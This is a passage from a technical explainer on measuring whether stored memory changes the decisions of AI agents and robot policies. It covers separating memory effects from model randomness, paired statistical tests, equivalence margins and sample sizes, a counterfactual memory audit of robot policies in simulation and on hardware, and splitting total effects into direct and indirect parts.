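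Even randomised retrieval can fail to detect the effect of records that work only in combination. On LongMemEval, the correctness score stayed near 0.2 until the model had every necessary record, then jumped to 0.73. Adding one missing record at random will therefore show little effect if another is still missing.

A record's effect also depends on the request. On LoCoMo, estimates for a particular question ranked necessary records above others 78% of the time, but pooling the estimates across questions reduced this to 58%. None of the averages Behnam and Wang tried predicted a record's value for new questions well; the correlations were at most 0.10. Finding that the seat note has no effect on a baggage decision doesn't show whether the user will need it when choosing a seat.

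An auditor with a frozen prompt can test a neglected record by swapping it for another of the same length, without waiting for the retriever to select it. Randomised retrieval is more useful when there are many candidates to test or the system is already in service, although the random records may make some users' answers worse. Both approaches require someone to choose which records to try. Behnam and Wang made sure that their pool included the necessary records. They also tested three practical ways to choose a pool without knowing the answers, but these methods found almost none of the necessary records.

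## Separating the effect from the model's own randomness

Suppose the refund desk approves a request with one set of notes in memory and denies it with another. On a close call this will often happen even if the notes have no effect. A model that approves a request with probability p gives different verdicts in two identical runs with probability

2p(1 − p)

If a model approves a request with probability p, two independent runs of the same prompt will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% when p is 0.5, 18% when it is 0.9 and 2% when it is 0.99. With no past cases attached, DeepSeek approved the Steam refund in one run out of six. If that is its true rate, two runs will disagree 28% of the time. A single pair of different verdicts is therefore weak evidence that memory mattered, especially on a close call.

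### Temperature zero and fixed seeds

Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the random seed can remove randomness from sampling, but neither guarantees that a hosted model will repeat its answer. At temperature zero, a language model always takes the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. With a fixed seed, it repeats the same sequence of random draws.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes sending one prompt about Richard Feynman to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

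The cause is the batching described earlier, which changes the order in which numbers are added and so how the results are rounded. For instance, a computer gives 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ but 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). With software that keeps the order the same for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, the fastest version of that software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Only someone who controls the server can choose to use this slower software.

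*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed fixes only the random draw, so it does not prevent variation caused by rounding. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this variation hardly matters for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but matters considerably for those between 0.2 and 0.8, where the choice is closer.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points to OpenAI's "system fingerprint" as a way to track unannounced model updates. An auditor should save the fingerprint with every reply. A change in it is a reason to rerun the affected comparisons, but an unchanged fingerprint does not guarantee identical output.

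### Shared draws, repeats and the order of runs

Experimenters who control the sampling can give both conditions the same random draws. Suppose a model approves a request whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below its approval probability, and a memory raises that probability from 50% to 60%. With separate draws, the two conditions give different verdicts in half of pairs. With shared draws, they differ only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6, which happens 10% of the time, and the memory causes every one of those differences. Shared draws help less in long replies, because once the wording diverges, the same random number is applied to a different sentence.

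*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) used this approach with agents that save notes to files. The researchers copied each run just after the agent's context was first replaced, then continued the copies with the same sampling state but different memories: the original notes, blank notes, or notes of matched length from another task. Blank notes lowered success by an average of 14.1 percentage points across four environments, and notes from another task lowered it by 11.5. These are net changes, so the share of runs whose outcome changed may be larger.

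With most hosted models, the experimenter has to measure the randomness instead, by running each case at least twice in each condition. These runs need to alternate between conditions, as in any hosted test. If both runs of condition A come before a model update and both runs of condition B come after it, the repeats within each condition will match, and the effect of the update will look like an effect of memory. A suitable order is A, B, B, A for one case and B, A, A, B for the next.

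### Subtracting the disagreement within conditions

In *ReplayLens*, Xu and colleagues correct for randomness with two fresh calls per condition. Each case then allows four comparisons between the conditions and one within each condition. The corrected disagreement is

average disagreement between conditions − average disagreement within conditions

If the state has no effect, both averages measure the same chance variation and the expected result is zero.

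A hypothetical audit runs each of 200 refund requests twice with memory A and twice with memory B. The verdicts disagree in 18% of comparisons between the memories. The two runs with memory A disagree in 11% of cases, and the two with memory B in 9%. Two runs with the same memory therefore disagree in 10% of cases on average, which leaves 18 − 10 = 8 percentage points of disagreement beyond the model's own randomness.

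The table gives one set of verdicts that would produce these figures. The last three columns show what each case contributes to the averages.

| Verdicts in the four runs | Cases | Between | Within | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 146 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same verdict twice with A, the opposite verdict twice with B | 18 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verdict varies with one memory only | 32 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
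| Verdict varies with both memories | 4 | 1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |

The corrected total is 18 − 2 = 16 cases' worth, or 8% of 200. The negative contributions in the last row are needed for the average to be zero when there is no effect, and they can make a corrected figure negative.

It would be a mistake to read the 8 points as "memory changed 8% of the decisions". If a request has approval probability p with one memory and q with the other, the expected corrected disagreement is

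p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

The figure therefore estimates the average *squared* change in approval probability. Memory could produce the same figure by completely reversing the decision on 8% of the requests, by shifting the probability by 50 points on 32% of them, or by shifting it by about 28 points on all of them. Reliably identifying which requests memory affected takes many more than two runs of each request per condition.

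### Changes that cancel

If we count only the first run with each memory, 20 requests go from approve under A to deny under B, and 16 go the other way. The verdict changes on 36 requests (18%), but the approval rate falls by only 2 percentage points (4 requests).

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the requests whose decisions changed. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 16 would occur 62% of the time (p = 0.62), so the audit gives no evidence that memory B makes approval less likely overall.

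The test doesn't measure how many outcomes changed. In one of the robot experiments by Luo and colleagues, blocking memory reads changed the outcome of only 10 episodes out of 200, but 9 of them went from success to failure, which gives p = 0.02. If 36 outcomes had changed, 18 in each direction, the test would give p = 1 even if blocking memory had caused every change. An auditor who wants to know whether decisions depend on memory also needs the corrected disagreement.

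The same study has a clear case of cancelling. Each simulated robot attempted a task twice, with records from the first attempt available in the second. It had to pick out a target colour from three options in one version of the task and from five in the other. Before the second attempt, the researchers replaced the contents of its memory with those from an episode with a different target colour.

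| Version | Pairs of runs | Outcomes changed | Net fall in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three colours | 193 | 16.06% | 3.63 points |
| Five colours | 195 | 12.31% | 2.05 points |

The percentages correspond to 19 successes lost and 12 gained in the first version, and 14 lost and 10 gained in the second. McNemar's test on those counts gives p-values of 0.28 and 0.54.

### Whether the content caused the changes

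This simulator is deterministic. When Luo and colleagues reran the second attempt with nothing altered, none of the 388 outcomes changed, so there was no chance variation to subtract. They then made two further edits to test whether the false colour in memory accounted for all the changed outcomes.

| Change to the stored memory | Outcomes changed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Every stored number moved by the smallest step the computer can represent | 11.9% |
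| Contents from an episode with the same target colour | 13.1% |
| Contents from an episode with a different target colour | 14.2% |

A numerically tiny edit to the robot's memory changed almost as many outcomes as a false colour did. Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the colour. Averaged over the two versions, the difference is 1.03 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −2.34 to +4.41. Editing the robot's memory affected its behaviour, but there is no clear sign that the robot was using the remembered colour.

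Even a perfectly repeatable system needs control edits, because exact repeats only show how much the output varies when nothing changes, and a trivial change may alter it more. Here, the tiny edit went through the routine that installs altered memories but the exact repeat did not, so the routine itself may have caused some of the 11.9%. Reinstalling the original contents unchanged through the same routine would have shown whether it did.

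The experiment is weak evidence about whether robots in general use such facts. The policy succeeded 34.0% of the time with three colours and 23.5% with five, barely above the 33.3% and 20% expected from guessing, so there was little skilled behaviour for a false memory to disrupt. The second attempt also showed the colour again, so the policy did not need the memory. In 17% to 30% of runs, at least one later decision was made without retrieving any intact substituted record, although parts of the substituted content often survived.

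Luo and colleagues made the same comparison on a simpler system, a scripted program that reads curated records to decide which drawer an object is in. Across 401 cases, the tiny edit and the same-fact swap changed no decisions, and the different-fact swap changed all of them. They did not try these edits on the robot arm that carries out the decisions, because repeating identical instructions to its controller changed about 27% of the outcomes.

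### The same pattern in language models

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) looked for cancelling changes in eight language models. They put about 10,000 tokens of invented words in front of up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each model answered every question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten different texts.

The researchers averaged the size of the change in accuracy on each question. This average would be above zero even if the text had no effect. For example, accuracy on a question that a model gets right half the time will differ by about 13 percentage points, on average, between two batches of 20 runs. The researchers estimated this noise by repeatedly drawing simulated "with text" and "without text" batches from the answers given without the text, then subtracted it from the measured average. They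 describe this as a correction for the noise floor, not an unbiased estimate of the effect.

The table gives some of the results in percentage points. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

| Model and benchmark | Net change in accuracy | Average size of change per question | Average fall on the worst-affected 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
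| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro did not change, but it fell by about 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. Gains and losses across questions often cancelled out, but not always, as the Gemini result shows.

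On MMLU-Pro, changes in one model's answers did not predict changes in another's (the correlation averaged 0.00), so an auditor cannot reuse a list of fragile questions from another model. A model's own uncertainty weakly predicted the changes. Its answers tended to change more, in either direction, on questions it answered inconsistently without the text, with a correlation of 0.21. The correlation looked much stronger when the researchers measured uncertainty and change from the same runs, because a chance streak of wrong answers then affected both measurements.

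A further test gave GPT-5.4 an irrelevant conversation in which it had answered 20 other questions, which is much closer to an agent's transcript than invented words are. This produced a larger average change per question than invented words, random tokens or web pages did. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect without removing it, lowering GPT-4.1's average change on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 points to 1.3.

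### Independent units and intervals

The invented audit has 800 verdicts but only 200 requests, and the four verdicts on one request are not independent evidence about how memory affects requests in general. To put an interval around the 8 points, the experimenter can use a *bootstrap*. They draw 200 requests at random from the original 200, allowing repeats and keeping each request's four verdicts together, then recalculate the corrected disagreement. They repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For the verdicts in the table above, it runs from about 4 to 12 points.

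The unit to resample may be larger than a single case. If the 200 requests came from 20 templates with ten variations each, the experimenter should resample templates, not requests. With a correlation of 0.2 between requests from the same template, the 200 requests would carry about as much information as 71 independent ones. Xu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra return four decisions in each reply, which gave 192 decisions per condition. They resampled the 48 sets of tasks that the decisions came from. In their robot audit, Zhang and colleagues treated clusters of paired episodes, rather than single readings, as the independent units.

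Bootstrapping can't estimate uncertainty when no outcomes in the sample change. If 200 pairs contain no changed outcomes, every resample also contains none, so the bootstrap interval runs from zero to zero. But a true rate of change as high as 1.5% would still be compatible with that result, according to an exact calculation.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

A detectable effect may still be too small to matter, so the experimenter should decide beforehand how large it must be. In the robot experiment with 9 successes lost and 1 gained, reading memory raised success from 69.5% to 73.5% while the camera was blacked out. Luo and colleagues had registered 10 points as the threshold for a meaningful benefit. The upper bound on the gain was 7.7 points, so they reported a real improvement below the threshold.

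Another of their experiments shows why the rule has to be set before the results are known. Across 72 pairs of runs on a different set of tasks, blocking memory lost 13 successes and gained 6, a difference of 7. The registered rule required at least 8. An experimenter choosing the rule afterwards could easily have justified a threshold of 7. The researchers called the result unresolved, which fits the interval of −7.3 to +25.8 points, since it includes zero.

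Many results that people report as "no effect" are also unresolved. In the refund audit, McNemar's test gave no evidence of a net change, but the 90% interval runs from a fall of 6.9 points in the approval rate to a rise of 2.9. To claim that memory makes no practical difference, the experimenter needs an *equivalence test*. They state a margin in advance, such as 5 points either way, and claim equivalence only if the whole 90% interval lies inside it. The refund audit fails this test because its interval includes falls of more than 5 points.

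Even a pass would show only that the net effect was small, since large changes in opposite directions could cancel out. To rule out a large effect on individual decisions, the experimenter has to set the margin on the corrected disagreement instead.

The comparison between false colours and same-colour swaps passed an equivalence test with a preregistered margin of 7.5 points. That margin is wide, given that the false colours changed only 14.2% of outcomes in total. Luo and colleagues chose it because simulations suggested that their sample could not support a narrower one, and the outcomes then varied more than the simulations had assumed. They later estimated that the test would pass 91% of the time if the colour had no effect, but also 70% of the time if it changed an extra 2.5% of outcomes. The result rules out a large effect of the colour, insofar as the swaps reached the robot, but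 not a small one.

### How many cases to run

For a net change, a rough guide to the number of cases is

n ≈ 7.84 × (share of cases that change) / (net change)²

The 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. If 18% of verdicts change, as in the refund audit, a net change of 10 points takes about 140 requests to detect, 5 points about 560, and 2 points about 3,500. Showing equivalence within 5 points takes about 620 requests if the true net change is zero.

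If verdicts vary as they do in the table, about 110 requests with four runs each, or 440 runs in total, would usually be enough to detect a corrected disagreement of 8 points. Detecting the 2-point change in the approval rate would take about 7,000 runs. Extra repeats make each request's result more precise, but they can't replace new requests, because 1,000 runs of one refund request don't show how the model would decide the next customer's.

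## A complete audit worked through: a robot that must remember where a block came from

In a single study of robots, Zhang and colleagues combined most of the steps described so far into a procedure they call the Counterfactual Memory Audit.

*RMBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced nine simulated tasks that a robot cannot do properly without memory. One of them, Put Back, is the block-returning task described earlier. It has four trays, and the robot moves the block to the centre, presses a button, and then returns the block.

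Chen and colleagues also built Mem-0, one of the two policies in the audit. A policy is the program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Mem-0 stores compressed images of the first view of the task, called the *anchor*, and of the 30 most recent views. The first view shows the block on its original tray. The recent views soon stop going back that far, and then only the anchor shows where the block came from. The other policy, BridgeVLA++, has a similar memory, made of an anchor image and selected later ones (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues analysed the two policies separately and did not change the weights of either in the simulated tests.

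### Two histories that end in the same place

To build a pair, the researchers ran two histories made only of movements that belong to the task. For example, the block came from the left tray in one history and the right tray in the other. The policy's own memory writer processed each history, so the robot could have acquired either memory in practice. Editing a stored image by hand doesn't guarantee this. Both histories ended with identical current inputs and the same physical scene.

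Next, the researchers queried the policy once with each memory. Mem-0 produces a movement by starting from random noise and refining it in steps, so they gave both queries the same noise. Each query returned a short series of movement commands.

The researchers saved both movements before scoring them. They then scored each movement twice, once as if the block had come from the left tray and once as if from the right. This "crossing" is central to the method and gives four scores for each pair and random seed. The robot never received information about which tray was correct.

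The audit needs a decision that the robot cannot make from the current image alone. *Present but Not Remembered* (Liao and Cao, 2026) tested a small policy, Octo-Small, on ordinary robot footage, where the current image usually contains everything the robot needs. Blacking out the current image completely made the policy rely significantly more on the previous one, but blurring it or covering part of it did not. An auditor who used such footage could find that memory had little effect simply because the robot did not need it.

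### The four levels

We call the two histories 0 and 1, and the movements saved with their memories A₀ and A₁. Each level is stricter than the one before.

**Sensitivity** is how much the movement changes when the memory changes:

S = average distance between A₀ and A₁

The distance is the root mean square difference between the two series of commands. It does not measure direction, so S can be large even if both movements head for the same tray.

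**Warranted choice** depends on which tray each movement heads for. Y₀(A) is +1 if movement A heads for the tray that history 0 warrants, −1 if it heads for the other tray, and 0 if it is ambiguous. Y₁(A) does the same for history 1. The score, which Zhang and colleagues call signed faithfulness, is

F = average of ½ [Y₀(A₀) + Y₁(A₁)]

In Put Back, a movement counts as a choice only if it brings the block closer to one tray than to the other by at least 5% of the distance between the trays. A robot that always heads for the same tray is right under one history and wrong under the other, so it scores 0.

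**Physical value** measures how far the block gets, using all four scores. V₀(A) is the progress that movement A makes towards the tray that history 0 warrants, and V₁(A) is its progress towards the other:

U = average of ½ [V₀(A₀) − V₀(A₁) + V₁(A₁) − V₁(A₀)]

Each half of the formula compares the two movements under the same history. If one tray is easier to reach, both movements score higher under that history, and the effect cancels out.

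Two invented robots illustrate how the levels differ. Progress is measured as a fraction of the distance between the trays, and moving towards one tray counts as moving the same amount away from the other.

| | Movement with the left-tray memory | Movement with the right-tray memory | F | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 0.30 to the left | 0.20 to the right | 1 | 0.50 |
| Robot B | 0.30 to the left | 0.28 to the left | 0 | 0.02 |

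Both robots respond to their memory. But Robot B goes left whatever it remembers, and its memory only changes how far it goes.

**Reliability** has no formula of its own. A pair is *fully reliable* only if the robot makes the warranted choice with both memories under every random seed the researchers registered in advance. For Put Back, that means six correct choices out of six.

In *Chameleon*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had already tested something close to the first two levels. Their robot adds several seasonings and must remember which ones it has added. They kept the network's query to its memory fixed and edited the stored traces of past events. The robot's choice followed the relevant trace 93% of the time with the original history and 87% of the time when they swapped that trace for another. Its accuracy was 40% when they removed the relevant trace and 90% when they removed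 only irrelevant ones. This is good evidence that the content of the trace mattered, but the 87% average does not show whether the failures are scattered or always involve the same histories.

### Put Back: right on average, reliable in a third of pairs

The table gives the results for Mem-0 on Put Back and on a second task, Swap.

| | Put Back | Later Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 64 | 24 |
| Pairs in which the movement changed | 64 | 24 |
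| Sensitivity, S | 0.054 | 0.059 |
| Correct choices | 72.9% | 50% |
| Signed faithfulness, F | 0.529 | 0 |
| Physical value, U | 0.185 | −0.019 |
| Fully reliable pairs | 20 | 0 |

On Put Back, the 72.9% should be compared with 50%, because a robot that ignored its memory would choose correctly under one history in every pair. The 95% interval, 67.7% to 78.1%, lies entirely above 50%, so memory clearly shifted Mem-0's choices towards the warranted tray. U is also clearly positive, with an interval from 0.155 to 0.215.

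The figures for choice can be checked against each other. F is the share of correct choices minus the share of wrong ones, and the correct, wrong and ambiguous shares add up to 1, so

F = 2 p(correct) + p(ambiguous) − 1

With F = 0.529 and p(correct) = 0.729, the ambiguous share must be 0.529 − 1.458 + 1 = 0.071, which leaves 0.200 for wrong choices. The 64 pairs, two memories and three seeds make 384 decisions. The only whole numbers that fit are 280 correct, 77 wrong and 27 ambiguous.

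Only 20 of the 64 pairs were fully reliable. If each of the six decisions in a pair had an independent 72.9% chance of being right, we would expect about 10 such pairs. There were twice as many because the failures were concentrated in particular pairs, mostly those involving one tray. When the block came from that tray, Mem-0 chose correctly only 11.5% of the time, compared with 86.5% to 97.9% for the other three trays. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a separate set of pairs.

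These rates fit an equal split of 96 decisions per tray. In that case, the difficult tray accounts for 85 of the 104 decisions that were not correct. It appears in 32 of the 64 pairs, and at most three of those could have been fully reliable, so at least 17 of the other 32 were. Mem-0 therefore used its memory fairly well for three trays and almost never for the fourth. Neither the average nor the count of reliable pairs would show this by itself.

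The audit does not explain what is wrong with the fourth tray. The researchers never moved it, so they do not attribute the fault to its position. The stored image might show the tray poorly, or the policy might fail to act on a good image. In *MomentMem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this kind of fault easier to locate by splitting the robot's program into one part that decides which camera images to save and another that uses them to act. They can then check whether the robot saved an image of each important event before judging what it did with it.

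### Swap: every movement changes and no choice does

In Swap, the robot exchanges two identical blocks using three trays and then presses a button. The researchers audited a late decision, just after the robot has picked up a block and before it heads for one of the empty trays. The correct tray depends on where the blocks were earlier.

Changing the memory changed the movement in all 24 pairs but never changed the chosen tray. Mem-0 was right half the time because its choice was correct for one of the two histories in each pair. By the formula above, F = 0 and p(correct) = 0.5 rule out ambiguous movements, so the robot headed clearly for a tray each time. Sensitivity was slightly higher than on Put Back, so an auditor who measured only the change in movement would have ranked the two tasks in the wrong order.

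The result does not depend on the 5% margin for counting a movement as a choice. With every margin the researchers tried, the choice of tray stayed the same in all the Swap pairs. On Put Back, the broad pattern also held for margins from 2.5% to 7.5%, and when they scored anywhere from the first 5 to the first 30 commands.

The timing of the decision mattered more. When the researchers audited Swap earlier in the task, the movements still changed with memory, but all of them were ambiguous. The same happened on a third task, Rearrange. The ambiguity disappeared once the robot had grasped and lifted the block, which is why they placed the Swap audit at that point.

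Mem-0's ordinary success rate did not reveal any of this. It succeeded in 19 of 20 Swap trials and all 20 Put Back trials. The Swap result was probably inflated by luck, since Chen and colleagues measured 67% over 100 trials, and Mem-0 succeeded in 26 of 36 undisturbed runs later in the audit study.

### Checking the audit itself

Memories of different trays also differ in incidental ways, such as the route the arm took. Zhang and colleagues therefore built 48 more Put Back pairs with two versions of each history. Both versions had the same original tray, number of memory updates and final scene, but the robot took a detour in one version and its mirror image in the other.

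Mem-0 chose correctly in 75.3% of cases after one detour and 75.7% after the other. The researchers ran equivalence tests with margins of 10 percentage points for choice and 0.05 for physical value, and the effect of the detour passed both. They also tested whether the detour changed the effect of the original tray, and that result passed too. They limit the claim to these two detours, which are mirror images and so about the mildest change of route possible.

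They also ran the audit on systems simple enough to inspect, whose behaviour they already knew. A controller programmed to head for the right tray scored F = 1 and, as expected, was correct in both directions on all 48 pairs. A policy with a recurrent memory also scored F = 1 on a task that required remembering a route. In a third test, the stored information sometimes changed or interfered with other information. As on Put Back, the average scores stayed positive even though some individual cases failed, 21.7% for the recurrent policies and 10.0% for policies that retrieve records.

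The remaining check used the same movement for both memories and gave F = 0 and U = 0. The formulas guarantee both zeros. When A₀ and A₁ are the same movement, heading for one tray means not heading for the other, so Y₀ and Y₁ cancel, as do the terms in U. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe it as a consistency check. It does not measure how often the audit would wrongly indicate that a real robot uses its memory.

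### Giving a robot another robot's past

The constructed pairs test one short movement from a prepared position. To test whether memory also affects what a robot goes on to do, the researchers interrupted ordinary Put Back runs at a preset event, replaced only the history, and let the robot continue. They either reinstalled the robot's own history or used a donor history from a run in which the block had come from a different tray.

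They recorded whether the robot completed the task and which tray it *committed* to, meaning the tray it approached steadily for the rest of the run. Each policy had 48 continuations per condition, from 24 pairs for BridgeVLA++ and 12 for Mem-0.

| Policy | Successes with its own history | Successes with the donor history | Committed to the donor's tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeVLA++ | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
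| Mem-0 | 47 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

The zero successes suggest that the memory worked. The donor history contained the wrong tray for this block, and every robot went to that tray. Replacing a history did almost no damage by itself, since robots with their own history reinstalled nearly always succeeded. The one robot that failed chose the right tray but didn't manage to place the block.

Another test compared the donor history with an empty memory. With the memory cleared, Mem-0 succeeded in 5 of 24 runs at an early event and 6 of 24 at a late one, close to the one in four expected from guessing among the trays. With the donor history, the robot's first steady movement went towards the donor's tray more often than with an empty memory, by 58 percentage points at the early event and 67 at the late one. Merely disturbing the memory would not steer the robot towards that particular tray.

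*SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar effects in a robot that keeps up to a minute of past video instead of selected images. In one task, the robot covers coloured blocks and must later find them. When the researchers replaced the video of it covering the red block with video from a run in which the red block was under a different cover, the robot chose the cover that hid the red block in the new video. Its choice did not change when the replacement video came from another run with the block under the same cover. In a counting task, hiding one completed pick-and-place from the video made the robot undercount by one and do an extra pick-and-place.

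Mem-0 was nearly perfect in the donor test but made the warranted choice only 72.9% of the time on the constructed Put Back pairs. One possible reason is that the constructed audit scores only the start of the movement, while the donor test follows the robot for longer, which gives it time to correct a wrong start before it commits. The prepared positions may also have been less familiar to the policy than those it reaches on its own. The experiments do not separate these explanations, so the 72.9% is best read as a result about first movements from prepared positions.

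### When an early reading looks like no choice at all

The same study shows that measuring too early can hide a model's use of memory. Zhang and colleagues interrupted Mem-0 at two points in Put Back and looked at the first movements after each history replacement. At the early point, these movements were all ambiguous, whatever length of movement they examined. Yet in all 24 runs with each kind of history, the robot went on to commit to the tray in that history. At the later point, as the robot grasped the block in the centre, 21 of the 24 first movements with each kind of history already headed for the matching tray.

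BridgeVLA++ showed the same contrast between the two tests. In the constructed audit, its movements changed with the memory, but all 96 were ambiguous and U was slightly negative. In the donor test, the same policy followed its memory every time. Counting the ambiguous movements as errors would have wrongly suggested that it could not use its memory. Ambiguity does not explain the late Swap decision, where the robot's first movement already headed for a definite tray, although it could still have changed course afterwards.

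### Restoring one image after a fault

In another experiment, the researchers wiped Mem-0's whole memory midway through Swap runs and then tried to repair it. In a first set of 24 runs, wiping the memory turned 12 successes into failures. Rebuilding it from the full record of what the robot had seen restored all 12 successes.

They then tested whether the anchor alone was enough. In 36 new runs, the robot continued for 30 or 90 commands after the fault before any repair.

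| Condition | Successes in 36 runs |
|---|---|
| No fault | 26 |
| Fault, no repair | 6 |
| Fault, original anchor restored | 20 |
| Fault, whole memory rebuilt | 20 |

Restoring the anchor improved the outcome of 15 runs and worsened one, a net gain of 38.9 percentage points (95% interval 27.8 to 50.0). The anchor takes up 4,096 bytes, 1/31 of the memory.

Without a repair, Mem-0 keeps updating its memory after the fault and stores the first new view it receives as a new anchor. In Swap, the robot may already have moved blocks by then, so it may work with a false record of the starting position rather than with no record.

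The anchor and the full rebuild gave equal results because of when the repair was made. By then, the robot had refilled its 30 recent views with new observations, so the two repaired memories were identical. A repair immediately after the fault would have been a harder test of whether the anchor is enough.

In the fault experiment, success fell from 72% to 17%, a loss similar in size to those found earlier. When Chen and colleagues removed the anchor from Mem-0's design, its success fell from 67% to 15% on Swap and from 90% to 35% on Put Back. But in a task where Mem-0 also keeps a record of completed steps, removing the anchor raised success from 68% to 92%. Their explanation is that the anchor adds nothing to that record and makes the robot rely on an outdated view of the scene.

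The restoration result is compatible with the late Swap decision, where memory changed no choices, because the repair affected everything the robot did afterwards, while the audit examined one movement at one stage. The anchor must matter somewhere in Swap, but the study does not identify where.

### Trials on a physical robot

Zhang and colleagues repeated the crossing on a real two-armed robot, after retraining Mem-0 for it. They used Put Back and a task called Repick, in which the robot must select the object it saw being lifted earlier. Each task had eight pairs of histories and 32 runs.

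| Outcome | Put Back | Repick |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct target | 6 | 8 |
| Chose the wrong target | 6 | 6 |
| Made no clear choice | 19 | 17 |
| Mixed or other | 1 | 1 |
| Completed the whole task correctly | 4 | 5 |

No pair was correct in all four of its runs. The robot finished handling the block in nine Put Back runs and took it to the wrong tray in five of them. Its direction of movement matched the history in 16 of the 32 runs.

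Changing the random seed moved the robot's joints by an average of 0.067 radians (about 4 degrees), nearly nine times as much as swapping the memory, which moved them by 0.0076 radians (less than half a degree). The researchers could attribute the small difference in the saved movements to memory only because they tested both memories with the same seeds. They then compared 16 Put Back runs with their counterparts under the other memory. The direction of movement followed the swapped history in three comparisons and changed the opposite way in another three. In most of the others it did not change.

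Shared seeds helped only with the saved movements. Recomputing those gave exactly the same commands, but when the robot carried out the same opening commands again, it did not always go in the same direction. Random seeds don't control small differences in grip and contact, which can add up.

These trials are weak evidence about memory, because the robot made no clear choice in more than half of the runs. The outcomes were also labelled by an operator, not by independent annotators who were unaware of the condition. Mem-0 has handled blocks poorly on real hardware in other tests too. It completed 17.5% of the physical Put Back trials run by Chen and colleagues, who blame most failures on imprecise handling. The video-based policy tested by Yin and colleagues returned the block correctly in 28 of 40 physical trials across four starting positions, where guessing would be right a quarter of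 the time. However, they used a different robot and more training examples.

### How far the results reach

Zhang and colleagues constructed the pairs deliberately, so the pairs do not show how often a robot faces such decisions. To find out whether these decisions occur without intervention, the researchers searched 96 ordinary runs with a detector that did not use the outcomes. It found such a decision in 86 runs, and the robot's choice was correct in 52, ambiguous in 22 and wrong in 12. The tasks were designed to require memory, so the share of runs with such a decision is weak evidence of how common they are in household or factory work. The researchers also could not exactly recreate the 24 late Swap pairs in ordinary runs, and they kept the two sets of results separate.

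In the ordinary runs, the final success rate was 55 percentage points lower when the robot failed to follow the history. This association may not be causal, because an awkward position might lead the robot to choose badly and also make it fail for other reasons.

The verdicts apply to the particular trained policies and tasks in the study. Zhang and colleagues also report two comparisons on held-out data in which their audit predicted no better than strong simple baselines. Someone who only wants to predict failures may therefore do just as well with a simpler measure.

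## Measuring effects that pass through later evidence and later decisions

Freezing the evidence blocks one of the main ways memory can affect an agent, because memory may influence which files the agent opens. Suppose the refund desk's agent keeps notes from earlier cases and chooses what to read. Its old notes include a reminder to check how long the customer has played. Its new notes, written after several similar complaints, include one to check whether an update removed an advertised feature. With the new notes, the agent opens the game's update history, finds that the co-op mode is gone, and approves the refund.

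An experimenter who froze the playing-time file for both versions would miss this effect. The agent would never see the update history, so the new notes might seem to matter little, even though they would change many verdicts in ordinary use.

### Splitting the total effect

To measure both parts, the experimenter lets the agent work freely with each set of notes and saves the files it opens. They then rerun the final decision with every combination of notes and files. The approval rates in this example are invented.

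| | Files opened with the old notes | Files opened with the new notes |
|---|---|---|
| Old notes | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| New notes | 0.45 | 0.70 |

Write Y(M, E) for the approval rate with notes M and files E, where 0 marks the old version and 1 the new one. The total effect compares the two combinations that occur in ordinary use:

Y(M₁, E₁) − Y(M₀, E₀) = 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30

The direct effect, with the files held fixed, is 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05 with the old files and 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 with the new ones. The *indirect effect* is the result of changing the files while keeping the notes the same. It is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 with the old notes and 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25 with the new ones.

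The direct effect is therefore a sixth or a third of the total, depending on which files the experimenter freezes, and both answers are correct. The total of 0.30 is the sum of either a direct effect of 0.05 and an indirect effect of 0.25, or a direct effect of 0.10 and an indirect effect of 0.20. Adding 0.05 and 0.20 instead falls short of the total by 0.05. This difference is the *interaction*, the extra change that appears only when the agent has both the new notes and the new files. Reporting all four approval rates avoids having to choose one split.

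These definitions come from medical statistics. In 1992 the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland distinguished the two versions of the direct effect, calling the first (0.05 here) "pure" and the second (0.10) "total". In 2001 the computer scientist Judea Pearl called the first version the "natural" direct effect and distinguished it from a "controlled" direct effect, for which the experimenter sets the intermediate variable to a chosen value. An audit that freezes one set of evidence measures a controlled direct effect, so its result applies to that evidence.

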